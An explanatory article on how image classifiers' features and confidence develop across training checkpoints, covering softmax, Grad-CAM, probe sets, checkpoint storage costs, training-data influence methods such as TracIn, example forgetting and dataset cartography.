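# How a classifier's features and confidence develop across training checkpoints

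## What can a series of checkpoints show that the finished classifier cannot?

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits. Most are neural networks, which compute these probabilities through many steps of simple arithmetic using a large set of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly at each step until the network's outputs agree with the labels on a collection of example images. People who want to explain a classifier have mostly examined it after the last step, but they can also save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and compare them.

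In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra argued for studying how models develop during training. The human tailbone has lost its original function, and she suggests that a trained network may likewise hold structures that were useful early in training but now do little. These leftovers are hard to tell from working parts if you have only the finished network. Saphra accepts that the finished network is enough to show that a neuron becomes active when a certain pattern is present, but she thinks it is harder to establish what the neuron is for without the training history.

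### From an image to a probability

A convolutional network, a common type for images, processes an image in layers, each of which slides small filters over the output of the layer beneath. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A feature is a pattern in the input that these numbers respond to. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) traced the activity in a network with a thousand classes back to the pixels that caused it. The second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards. The tracing also showed that one map in the fifth layer, which responded to a set of pictures with little else in common, was responding to the grass in the background.

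Some researchers define "feature" more strictly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count something as a feature only if it also has a causal effect on what the model does. The looser definition suits a training record better, because a pattern may be present in a network long before the output depends on it, if it ever does.

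The last layer combines the features into one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. For a classifier with three classes, the digits 7, 2 and 1, the probability of a 7 is

p(7) = exp(z₇) / [exp(z₇) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₁)]

where z₇, z₂ and z₁ are the logits. Confidence means the probability that the classifier assigns to a class, and true-label confidence is the probability it assigns to the correct one. The probabilities always sum to one, so confidence in one class cannot rise unless confidence in some other class falls. As the textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* explains, only the gaps between logits matter: add five to all of them and every probability stays where it was.

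A classifier that gives answers with 0.94 confidence may be right more or less often than 94 times in 100, and only a test on fresh data can show which. Confidence can also grow without the classifier learning anything new about the images. Once a simple classifier gets every training image right, multiplying all its weights by the same factor greater than 1 pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing any of its answers.

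Training reduces a quantity called the loss. For one image, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the true-label confidence, which is near zero when the classifier is confidently right and very large when it is confidently wrong. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss would rise or fall as each weight increased. Gradient descent changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the calculation on the next batch of images. One full pass through the training data is an epoch. Zeiler and Fergus trained on 1.3 million images in batches of 128, so each epoch took about ten thousand steps. They stopped after 70 epochs, so their finished network was the last of about 700,000 versions.

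A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used checkpoints to display a sample of features at eight points between epoch 1 and epoch 64. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper layers took 40 to 50.

Comparing checkpoints fairly requires a fixed set of inputs. The average loss, which most people watch during training, is a crude measure. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* gives the example of a bump in a language model's loss curve, which may come from a batch of gibberish or from the formation of an important new ability. The post suggests running a fixed group of examples, called a probe set, through every checkpoint and recording the loss on each example separately. Since the inputs never vary, any change in the outputs comes from the weights.

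A probe set also makes it possible to compare explanations over time. An attribution map scores each part of an input for how much it contributed to an output; for images, people often call it a saliency map. Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, produces one as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and take the logit of one class, say 7.
2. For every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer, calculate how much that logit would rise if the activity in the cell rose slightly. This is a gradient again, but of the logit, and with respect to activity instead of weights.
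3. Average these gradients within each feature map. The average is the map's weight: how much its pattern counts towards a 7.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the maps together, and set negative values to zero.

The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells in the older networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, which is then enlarged to fit the image. It marks the regions that raise the chosen class's score and leaves out those that lower it. Repeating the procedure on the same images at successive checkpoints shows how the regions supporting that class change during training. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) applies the same idea to text, comparing the ranking of important words from one epoch to the next.

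The feature that responds most strongly to a picture may not be the one that most affects its classification. Zeiler and Fergus tested influence more directly by sliding a grey square over a picture and watching the probability of the correct class. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but covering the wheel lowered that probability more than covering the lettering did.

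### One image at four checkpoints

Suppose a probe set contains a handwritten 7, and the three-digit classifier gives the following results for it. The logits are invented, and the probabilities are computed from them with softmax.

| Checkpoint | Logit for 7 | Logit for 2 | Logit for 1 | p(7) | p(2) | p(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
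| B, early | 0.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| C, middle | 0.5 | −3.0 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| D, finished | 2.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

At checkpoint C, for instance, the three exponentials are 1.65, 0.05 and 1.35. They add up to 3.05, and 1.65 divided by 3.05 is 0.54.

The classifier in this example separates 7 from 2 early and from 1 late. This order comes from a real result in *Why Does It Look There?* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents I2X, a method that links changes in features to changes in confidence. The paper found that a network separated 7 from 2 and 6 before it separated 7 from 1 and 9.

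Between A and B, the true-label confidence rises from 0.33 to 0.47, although the logit for 7 does not change. Only the logit for 2 changes, and the probability that 2 loses is split equally between 7 and 1. At B the classifier still cannot tell this 7 from a 1, but a plot of true-label confidence alone would suggest that it had got better at recognising a 7. From C to D, nearly all of the gain in true-label confidence comes from the probability held by 1. The logit for 2 rises by one over the same interval, but its probability falls because the logit for 7 rises by two.

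For this reason, the gaps between logits show the classifier's development more clearly than any single probability does. Across the four checkpoints, the lead of 7 over 2 is 0, 2.0, 3.5 and 4.5, and its lead over 1 is 0, 0, 0.2 and 3.0. Accuracy would be even less useful, because 7 is already the top answer at C, by only 0.2. A count of correct answers therefore shows no change between C and D, when most of the separation from 1 happens.

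The form of the loss helps explain the shift from one rival to the other. Dive into Deep Learning shows that a step of gradient descent pushes each wrong class's logit down in proportion to the probability the model assigns to that class. At B, this push is about seven times as strong on 1 as on 2. To separate the digits, the network also needs a feature that differs between a 7 and a 1.

The last row alone still shows that 1 is the closer rival, but it doesn't show the order in which the classifier separated 1 and 2. A classifier that had separated 1 first and 2 last could have finished with the same numbers.

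An attribution map of the finished classifier also leaves out its history. Suppose a Grad-CAM map at D is bright along the top stroke of the 7. To the extent that we trust the map, it shows where the finished classifier's evidence lies, but we need maps from earlier checkpoints to see when the stroke became evidence. If the stroke is dim at B and C and bright at D, it became important in the same period in which the classifier began to separate 7 from 1. Neither the location nor the timing of the evidence explains why the classifier came to depend on the stroke. Saphra makes a similar distinction in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), where she says that most researchers ask how a model works and she asks why it works that way.

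### When a sequence counts as a cause

The invented record does not establish that the classifier learned to tell 7 from 1 because it began using the top stroke. Saphra, though enthusiastic about checkpoints, writes in The Gradient that "Causal claims require interventions!" A change in the size of the training steps might have altered both the map and the confidence. The map might also have changed because the confidence did, or at least along with it. The two curves are not independent measurements, since Grad-CAM computes its weights from the logit for 7, and the same logit is used to calculate the probability.

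In an intervention, a researcher deliberately changes one thing in a training run and compares the result with a control, an otherwise identical run without the change. Checkpoints make this comparison unusually clean because a researcher can continue training from the same saved copy in several ways, a design that Barez and colleagues call a forked run. To test whether the top stroke of the 7 helps the classifier separate it from 1, a researcher could start two continuations from checkpoint C with the same images in the same order. One would have the top stroke of every 7 blanked out, and the other would have an equally large patch blanked out elsewhere on every 7. If the separation stalls only in the first continuation, and does so again when the whole experiment is repeated from other random weights, there is good evidence that the stroke is a cause. Li and colleagues similarly intervene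 on the data by leaving out images that contain a suspect pattern, with further training on the full set as the control.

Intervening on the network itself is more common, usually through ablation, which means switching off some neurons in the finished model to see what stops working. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that ablation removes a neuron from a network that trained with it, so the method cannot establish whether the network needed to develop that neuron. Ablation can also miss an important property if several neurons share it and the remaining ones compensate for the loss.

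The researchers studied class-selective neurons, which respond strongly to one class and weakly to the others. They added a term to the loss that penalised selectivity during training and compared the results with networks trained without the penalty, using 20 random starts for each setting. Lowering selectivity raised test accuracy by more than two percentage points in one small network, which makes the neurons seem useless or even harmful.

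*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) then tracked class selectivity from epoch to epoch in ResNet-50, a larger image network. In the early and middle layers of the finished networks, removing the most selective neurons hurt accuracy less than removing neurons at random. But across the checkpoints, selectivity in those layers rose sharply in the first epoch and fell back over the next few, and removing the selective neurons did relatively more damage during that early phase than later.

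This sequence was only suggestive, so the team tested it. They strongly penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers, either from the start of training or from a later epoch, and used unpenalised networks as controls, with five networks in each of the main conditions. The penalty lowered accuracy throughout training when it was applied from the start, but made little difference when it began at epoch 1 or later. Because only the starting time varied, the comparison is good evidence that something about the first epoch matters, which examining the finished network would have missed.

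This result is weaker evidence that selectivity itself is indispensable. A heavy penalty may disturb more than selectivity in an untrained network, and a mild penalty did little harm even when applied from the start. When the team lifted the heavy penalty after a few epochs, the networks recovered slowly, over 20 or more epochs. The strength of the penalty may also partly explain why Leavitt and Morcos saw an improvement where Ranadive and colleagues saw damage, though the networks and images differed too.

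Even a comparison of many finished models can miss a relationship that appears during training. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra describes an example from language models that fill in missing words. Some of their internal components track grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its subject. Across 25 finished models, the strength of this tracking had no significant correlation with grammatical ability. During training, however, the tracking appeared abruptly, and grammatical ability jumped immediately afterward. Saphra and her co-authors then altered the training and found that suppressing the tracking kept the model poor at grammar throughout, while encouraging it made the jump happen earlier.

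## What should be saved during training, and how often?

Researchers have to choose what to record before a training run begins. The smallest useful record contains only the network's outputs on the probe set, saved at intervals. A larger record contains checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights. The largest contains every weight update, so a researcher can account for the final weights step by step.

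### The cost of each record

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-50 for two epochs on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, in batches of 128. This took 938 updates, and they analysed the network every 40 updates. Saving one copy before training and one after every 40th update gives 24 checkpoints. Their probe set was a random tenth of the training images, or 6,000. The sizes below are based on ResNet-50's weights, which number about 25.6 million and take 4 bytes each.

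| Record | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs at 24 moments | 24 × 6,000 images × 10 classes × 4 bytes | 5.8 MB |
| Outputs after every update | 938 × 6,000 × 10 × 4 bytes | 225 MB |
| One checkpoint | 25.6 million × 4 bytes | 102 MB |
| 24 checkpoints | 24 × 102.4 MB | 2.5 GB |
| Every update | 938 × 102.4 MB | 96 GB |

About two million of those weights are in an output layer for a thousand classes, so a version that classifies ten digits is about 8% smaller.

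Outputs take up little space, but they take time to compute. A training step takes about as long as three forward passes over its 128 images. Running all 6,000 probe images after every update would make the whole run about 17 times as long. With 500 probe images, the run would take a little over twice as long.

Saved outputs are enough to plot confidence curves, but testing a new image or drawing a Grad-CAM map later requires the weights. Checkpoints also make forked runs possible, provided they include the internal state of the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into updates. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight, so a checkpoint from which training can properly resume is three times as large as the weights alone, about 307 MB. With such a checkpoint and the order of the images, a researcher can also replay the 40 updates before the next checkpoint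 and save the weights after each one, as long as the hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly.

Summary statistics of the weights, such as their norms, means and variances, take less storage than the weights themselves. An ICLR blog post describes a statistical model fitted to a sequence of these statistics from a small network learning modular addition. The model, which was not given the loss, divided training into three phases that roughly matched memorising, generalising and settling down. These statistics can suggest which parts of training to examine more closely, but they don't identify the examples on which the network changed.

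Compression saves only a modest amount of space because, although neighbouring checkpoints hold nearly the same numbers, the last digits of each weight look almost random. In *ULPack*, Srinivasan Ashok (2026) stored each checkpoint as its difference from the previous one, and two language models with 4-byte weights still took up 71% and 79% of their original size. This hardly matters for an image classifier trained on MNIST, but one checkpoint every thousand steps for BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, would fill about 30 terabytes.

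### Even spacing or a dense start

Evenly spaced checkpoints are separated by the same number of updates, so researchers can directly compare how much the network changes in each interval. But networks change fastest at the beginning, so even spacing can miss much of the early change. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, followed ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network reached 55% accuracy by the end of the first epoch, after 400 updates, and finished at 91.5%. In the first ten updates alone, the gradients were very large and many weights changed sign.

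Saving this network once per epoch would miss everything between the untrained copy and one that is already more than halfway to its final accuracy. Features can also change most in the early epochs. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) found that the filters in a larger network, which learned to tell aeroplanes from cars, changed much more between epochs 0 and 3 than between epochs 3 and 20.

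Many projects therefore save checkpoints often early in training and less often later. One example is Pythia, a family of language models released for research on training. According to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, including one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. That leaves 11 from before step 1,000. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) also uses short intervals between checkpoints at first and longer ones later.

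The MNIST run could save more checkpoints early in training without using more storage. It could save them at updates 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, then 16 more at even intervals, for the same total of 24. Six of these fall between the untrained network and update 40, where the even schedule has none. The later intervals would grow from 40 updates to about 55. The analysis would also have to account for the unequal intervals, because a large change between updates 512 and 567 may be slower per update than a small one between updates 2 and 4.

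Some findings depend on how far apart the checkpoints are. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) extracted the main directions in which the weights moved during training, using every checkpoint from a set of runs, then every second, fifth and tenth. The individual directions changed with the spacing, but the number needed to describe a run stayed small and nearly the same. Researchers can easily run a similar test by repeating their analysis with half of the checkpoints and distrusting any result that changes.

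### Keeping the measurements comparable

Ordinary training code can spoil the comparison between two checkpoints even when the probe set is fixed. For example, ResNet-50 contains batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature to a standard mean and spread. During training, these layers take the mean and spread from the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. In evaluation mode, they use running averages from earlier batches, so the output depends on the image alone.

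If a researcher forgets to switch to evaluation mode before running the probe set, the curves are noisy and each pass alters the network by updating batch normalization's running averages with probe images. These averages are not trainable weights, so a checkpoint that contains only the trainable weights is not enough to reproduce the network's outputs.

Evaluation mode has its own weakness at the start of training. In a common setting, each new batch contributes a tenth of the running average, so after ten updates about 35% of the average (0.9 to the tenth power) still comes from its arbitrary starting value. Poor outputs at that point may come from the averages rather than the weights. Recomputing the averages from a fixed set of training images at each early checkpoint avoids this problem.

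A separate pass over unaltered probe images at each checkpoint keeps the inputs the same across checkpoints and uses the same weights for every image. Logging the outputs that training already produces takes no extra computation, but those outputs vary in both respects. Many training programs use augmentation, which means cropping, shifting or flipping each image at random, so the network receives a different version of the image in every epoch. Images late in an epoch are also processed with newer weights than images early in it.

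Each image needs a permanent identifier, stored beside its outputs, because training code usually reshuffles the images every epoch. Without identifiers, the seventeenth row of outputs may belong to a different digit each time, with no visible sign of the error. The identifiers of the images in each training batch are also worth saving, because without them nobody can tell which images produced an update. For the MNIST run, they take up less than half a megabyte.

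### Splitting a response into single updates

If every update is saved, a researcher can calculate how much each one contributed to a response of the finished network. *Explaining Deep Learning Representations by Tracing the Training Process* (Pfahler and Morik, 2022) describes an early method. Its networks are small by today's standards, but the arithmetic is simple and applies to larger ones.

A layer multiplies its input h, a list of numbers from the layer below, by its weight matrix W. The product Wh is the pre-activation, to which the layer then applies a simple non-linear function. The finished matrix is the initial matrix W₀ plus all the updates Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on up to the last, Δ_T. The pre-activation therefore splits into a sum:

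Wh = W₀h + Δ₁h + Δ₂h + … + Δ_T h

Each update's score is the dot product of its contribution with the total, (Δₜh) · (Wh). The score is high if the contribution is large and points in the same direction as the total, and negative if it points the other way.

In an invented example, a layer has two inputs, two outputs and three updates, and h is (2, 1). The first update added a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so it contributes (1×2 + 1×1, 0), or (3, 0). The table gives the other contributions. The cosine in the last column measures only direction.

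| Source | Contribution | Dot product with the total | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | (1, 1) | 7 | 0.99 |
| Update 1 | (3, 0) | 9 | 0.60 |
| Update 2 | (0, 2) | 8 | 0.80 |
| Update 3 | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0.14 |
| Total | (3, 4) | 25 | 1.00 |

The dot products add up to 25, the squared length of the total, so each can be read as a share of that 25. Of the three updates, update 1 has the largest share because it is the longest, although update 2 is more closely aligned with the total.

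Pfahler and Morik's published sum has no term for the initial weights. In the example, this would leave out 7 of the 25 points, and the remaining contributions would add up to (2, 3) instead of (3, 4). Real networks start from random weights, so the term is not zero. Saving the initial weights as one extra checkpoint is enough to include it.

A second limitation is harder to repair. The input h comes from the finished network, but the layer below was producing different values when the first update took place. The score therefore measures what an old update contributes to the response now, not what it did to the response at the time. It also leaves out updates to the lower layers, even though those updates changed h.

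When an update is computed from a batch of 128 mixed images, its score can't be attributed to any one of them. Pfahler and Morik built each batch from a single class so that they could at least attribute the update to a class, such as frogs or trucks. Batch normalisation interferes with this approach because it gives every feature a standard spread within the batch, which in a batch of frogs forces apart values that should be similar.

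To address this, they added "ghost samples" from every class, which count towards the mean and spread but not towards the loss. Of the 128 images in a batch, 40 were ghosts, four from each class. When calculating the mean and spread, they also gave the other 88 images combined only the weight of one ghost image.

Pfahler and Morik trained VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers, in this way on CIFAR-10. It reached 82% accuracy on test images, which they acknowledge is below the best results of the time. For a picture of a truck, updates from truck batches aligned most closely with the response in a late layer. In a middle layer, car batches also had a strong influence, and in an early layer the classes hardly differed. In one late layer, the most influential images sometimes came from a confusing mixture of classes. They traced these cases to the first updates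 of the untrained network, which were very large.

The best evidence that the scores are informative comes from their second experiment, on a network that classified graphs of interacting proteins. In all but the last two layers, the scores were almost the same for every class, which suggested that most of the layers were unnecessary. They then trained a version with only one graph layer, and it was about as accurate as the full network (71% versus 71.5%).

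Saving all 11,685 updates to VGG-16, a 129 MB model, filled 1.5 terabytes and made training take about five and a half times as long. Each explanation took ten minutes, most of it spent moving old updates from disk to the processor.

### Estimating influence from a few checkpoints

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, a method that needs only a handful of checkpoints to estimate how much training on one example, z, reduced the loss on another, z′. Each time the network trains on z, its weights shift and the loss on z′ rises or falls a little. If the network trained on one example at a time, adding up these changes would give the exact answer, but this would require recomputing the loss on z′ after every update.

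TracIn replaces each change with an estimate from gradients. If the gradients of the loss on z and on z′ point the same way, a step that lowers one loss also lowers the other. The practical version makes this comparison at saved checkpoints only:

influence of z on z′ ≈ sum over checkpoints i of ηᵢ × [gᵢ(z) · gᵢ(z′)]

Here gᵢ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the step size. The formula assumes that the network trains on each example exactly once between checkpoints. This is true of checkpoints saved at the end of each epoch, but not of those saved every 40 updates on MNIST, because 40 updates cover only 5,120 of the 60,000 digits. Pruthi and colleagues still consider the score useful in that case.

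"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" tests its method on a network trained on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the training images wrongly labelled. A wrongly labelled image should have an unusually strong influence on its own loss, because few other images support its label. All the training images were ranked by this self-influence, using checkpoints 30 epochs apart and only the network's last layer. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrongly labelled images, compared with less than 50% for two other methods.

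The checkpoint from epoch 30 also flagged more mislabelled deer and frogs, while the one from epoch 150 flagged more mislabelled trucks. Pruthi and colleagues think this is probably because the network learns different classes at different times. Barez and colleagues point out that each checkpoint adds its own term to the sum, so the separate terms indicate when an example had the most influence.

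The best checkpoint schedule for TracIn differs from the best one for watching features form. Pruthi and colleagues recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, with more of them where it falls faster. They advise against using checkpoints from the very beginning, when the loss fluctuates, or the end, when the gradients are tiny. On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training gave scores closer to the step-by-step scores than the last checkpoint did.

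### Why it matters when the network sees an example

The checkpoint version of TracIn gives two identical images the same score, even if the network saw one in its first batch and the other in its last. The step-by-step version almost certainly gives them different scores (*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, 2022). Pruthi and colleagues consider the equal scores an improvement, because the order of the images changes from run to run. However, the order matters when explaining one particular run, because it is part of how the network was trained in that run.

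An update's share of the final weights depends on when it happens, and is not the same as its effect on them. Suppose a network has a single weight that starts at 0. Every example pulls it towards 1, and each update covers half of the remaining distance. Three updates add 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the weight ends at 0.875. A decomposition like Pfahler and Morik's credits the first update with 57% of that. Without the first update, though, the other two would have added 0.5 and 0.25, and the weight would have ended at 0.75. That is only 0.125 lower, because the later updates make up for most of the loss. Skipping either of the other updates instead would also lower the final weight by 0.125.

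Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, define influence in this second way, as the change in the final loss when an example is removed from one step and everything else in the run stays the same. Retraining for every example would take far too long, so they estimate the change by following the example's gradient forward through the later updates, each of which multiplies its effect by a factor that depends on the step size and the curvature of the loss. In the toy case the factor is 0.5, so two later updates shrink the first update's effect from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125.

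On a small MNIST network, the estimates closely matched the results of removing examples and retraining. Estimates from influence functions, a standard method that uses only the finished model, matched those results poorly.

In the language model Pythia-410M, training examples from a brief period at the start had a large influence on the final model. Examples from a long middle period had little influence, and influence then rose gradually towards the end. The proposed explanation is that early gradients are so large that their effects survive, while an example from the middle period matters less because similar examples later teach the model much the same thing.

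In the same study, selecting the training data carefully only during the first period, less than 4% of training, gave about half the benefit of selecting it throughout. This is evidence that the start of training is important, but the model saw each text only once, and a classifier that sees every image dozens of times may behave differently. The method also assumes plain gradient descent, so it is only approximate for Adam.

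An example's influence can change from helpful to harmful during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to list the properties of various animals and plants. Training on the dog helped the network learn the sparrow's properties while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but hurt while it was learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern. When they removed examples for only short periods, the loss changed most if the removal coincided with the peak in estimated influence. A single score for the whole run adds the help and the harm together, so it may be near zero even though the example mattered in both periods.

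## How does confidence in a single example change during training?

The outputs saved at each checkpoint can be used to plot the classifier's confidence in the true label over training, with one curve per example. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which is too many curves to read one by one, so researchers summarize each curve with a few numbers.

### Turning a curve into numbers

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted how often a network lost the right answer to an example after finding it. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, averaged the confidence over training and measured how much it moved. If p₁ to p_E are the true-label confidences at the end of epochs 1 to E, the main measures are:

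- The epoch first learned is the first epoch at which the true label is the classifier's top answer.
- A forgetting event occurs when the true label is the top answer at one epoch but not at the next.
- The mean confidence is μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_E) / E.
- The variability is the standard deviation, σ = √([(p₁ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²] / E).

The "true" label here is the dataset's label, even if it is wrong. In the invented traces below, the classifier again has only three classes, the digits 7, 2 and 1. All three images are labeled 7, but the last one is really a 1. The probability of a 2 is negligible throughout, so 7 is the top prediction whenever its probability exceeds 0.5.

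| | Easy 7 | Ambiguous 7 | 1 mislabelled as 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Epoch 2 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Epoch 3 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Epoch 4 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Epoch 5 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Epoch 6 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Epoch first learned | 1 | 2 | never |
| Forgetting events | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean confidence | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Variability | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

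For the ambiguous 7, the six confidences add up to 3.30, so their mean is 0.55. The squared distances from that mean add up to 0.265. Dividing by six gives a variance of 0.044, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, 0.21.

The mislabelled digit has zero forgetting events, like the easy one, because the network never learned it. Toneva and colleagues therefore rank never-learned examples as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often. They call an example "unforgettable" only if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again.

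All of these numbers depend on when training stops. Suppose the run continues for six more epochs and the network memorises the wrong label, with its confidence in that label going through 0.30, 0.60, 0.90, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.99. The mislabelled digit's mean rises to 0.45 and its variability to 0.39, nearly twice that of the ambiguous 7 after six epochs. The digit also meets the definition of unforgettable, because the network learned its label at epoch 8 and kept predicting that label.

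Forgetting counts also depend on when researchers check each image. Toneva and colleagues checked an image only when it came up in a training batch, just before the update. This misses any forgetting and relearning between two appearances, so their count is a lower bound.

Papers also define confidence differently. *SOI Matters* (Vassef, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of plot as Swayamdipta and colleagues but defines confidence as the average of the highest probability, whichever class it belongs to. By that definition, the mislabelled digit scores 0.90 over its first six epochs instead of 0.10, because the network assigns a high probability to the class 1.

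### Examples that a network never forgets

A network often loses its ability on an old task when it trains on a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Toneva and colleagues asked whether something similar happens within a single task. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and on permuted MNIST, which shuffles the pixels of every digit in the same way, and a larger network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. They called an image unforgettable if the network learned to classify it correctly and never misclassified it later in training. The share of training images that were unforgettable in all five runs was 91.7% for MNIST, 75.3% for permuted MNIST and 31.3% for CIFAR-10.

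One experiment measured how much forgetting happens by chance by shuffling the gradients from a normal run and using them as random updates. These updates caused at most two forgetting events per image, and mostly fewer than one. The forgetting counts from normal training also agreed closely from run to run.

They then deleted images from the training set, starting with the least forgotten, and retrained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, deleting 30% left test accuracy about the same, and deleting 35% lowered it by less than 0.2 percentage points. Deleting images at random lowered accuracy much sooner. About 50% of the images in permuted MNIST and 80% in MNIST could be deleted without harm.

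A separate experiment alternated training between 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that the network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once. Training on the forgettable images alone did little harm to accuracy on the unforgettable ones, but training on the unforgettable images alone caused heavy forgetting of the forgettable ones. Apparently, the network can learn most of what it needs to classify the unforgettable images from the forgettable ones.

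Toneva and colleagues compare forgettable examples to support vectors, the examples closest to the boundary between two classes, which determine where a maximum-margin classifier puts that boundary. One of their results fits this comparison only loosely, because the network's outputs for frequently forgotten images swung widely instead of just staying near the boundary. The more often the network forgot an image, the further the correct logit tended to fall below the highest other logit when the image was forgotten (a rank correlation of −0.74).

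Many forgettable images looked unusual, such as a truck against a brown background, while the unforgettable ones included a plane in a clear sky. Wrong labels also cause forgetting. When 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were randomly changed, the relabelled images were the most forgotten, and none was unforgettable. With the original labels, deleting 5,000 images generally did more damage when the images were more forgettable, but deleting the most forgettable ones did less damage than deleting those ranked just below them. A high forgetting count can therefore mean either that an example is useful or that its label is wrong.

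### Easy, hard and ambiguous regions

Mean confidence and variability together separate some of these cases. Swayamdipta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a pretrained language model, on four text datasets and plotted each training example by these two measures. Most examples had high confidence and low variability, which the researchers call easy to learn. They call examples with low values of both hard to learn, and those with high variability ambiguous. The invented digits would be easy, ambiguous and hard, in that order.

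The team then trained new models, each on a third of the data chosen in a different way. The table below shows results for WinoGrande, in which the model chooses which of two words fills a blank in a sentence. The last column is accuracy on WSC, a similar test that other researchers collected independently.

| Training data | WinoGrande accuracy (%) | WSC accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7 | 86.0 |
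| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Third with the highest mean confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Third chosen by forgetting | 75.5 | 84.8 |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7 | 87.6 |

Training on the most ambiguous third of the data gave higher accuracy on WSC than training on the whole dataset, and came within a point of it on WinoGrande. Training on a random third, a control of the same size, gave lower accuracy on both tests. The other datasets showed the same pattern, though on SNLI, which has about half a million sentence pairs, even a random third came within a point of the whole dataset's accuracy on the standard test.

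When trained on only the most ambiguous 17% or less of WinoGrande, the model performed at chance, although random subsets of most of these sizes still worked. Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with easy examples let the model learn, and it then beat the model trained on the random subset on WinoGrande but not on WSC. Training seems to need some easy examples to get started, even if a large dataset has many more of them than necessary.

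Low confidence can also help identify bad labels. The team flipped 1% of the WinoGrande labels, choosing examples that had been easy, and retrained the model. The model's confidence in the flipped examples dropped, and a simple classifier learned to spot them from mean confidence alone. On the original data, this classifier flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples and 15,000 of about 500,000 SNLI examples.

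Two of the researchers then relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. They judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. For SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%. In one hard-to-learn example, Amy's handwriting is meticulous and Cynthia's is sloppy, but the dataset labels Amy as the careless one.

### Do these scores pick good training data?

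Recent tests support a narrower claim than the early experiments suggested. In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) tested the forgetting count and another popular score, EL2N, by deleting increasing shares of a synthetic dataset, MNIST and CIFAR-10 until almost no examples remained. EL2N is the distance between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others) early in training, averaged over several networks. If a network gives an image of a 7 probabilities of 0.54 for 7, 0.02 for 2 and 0.44 for 1, the differences from the ideal are −0.46, 0.02 and 0.44, so the image's score from that network is √(0.46² + 0.02² + 0.44²), or 0.64.

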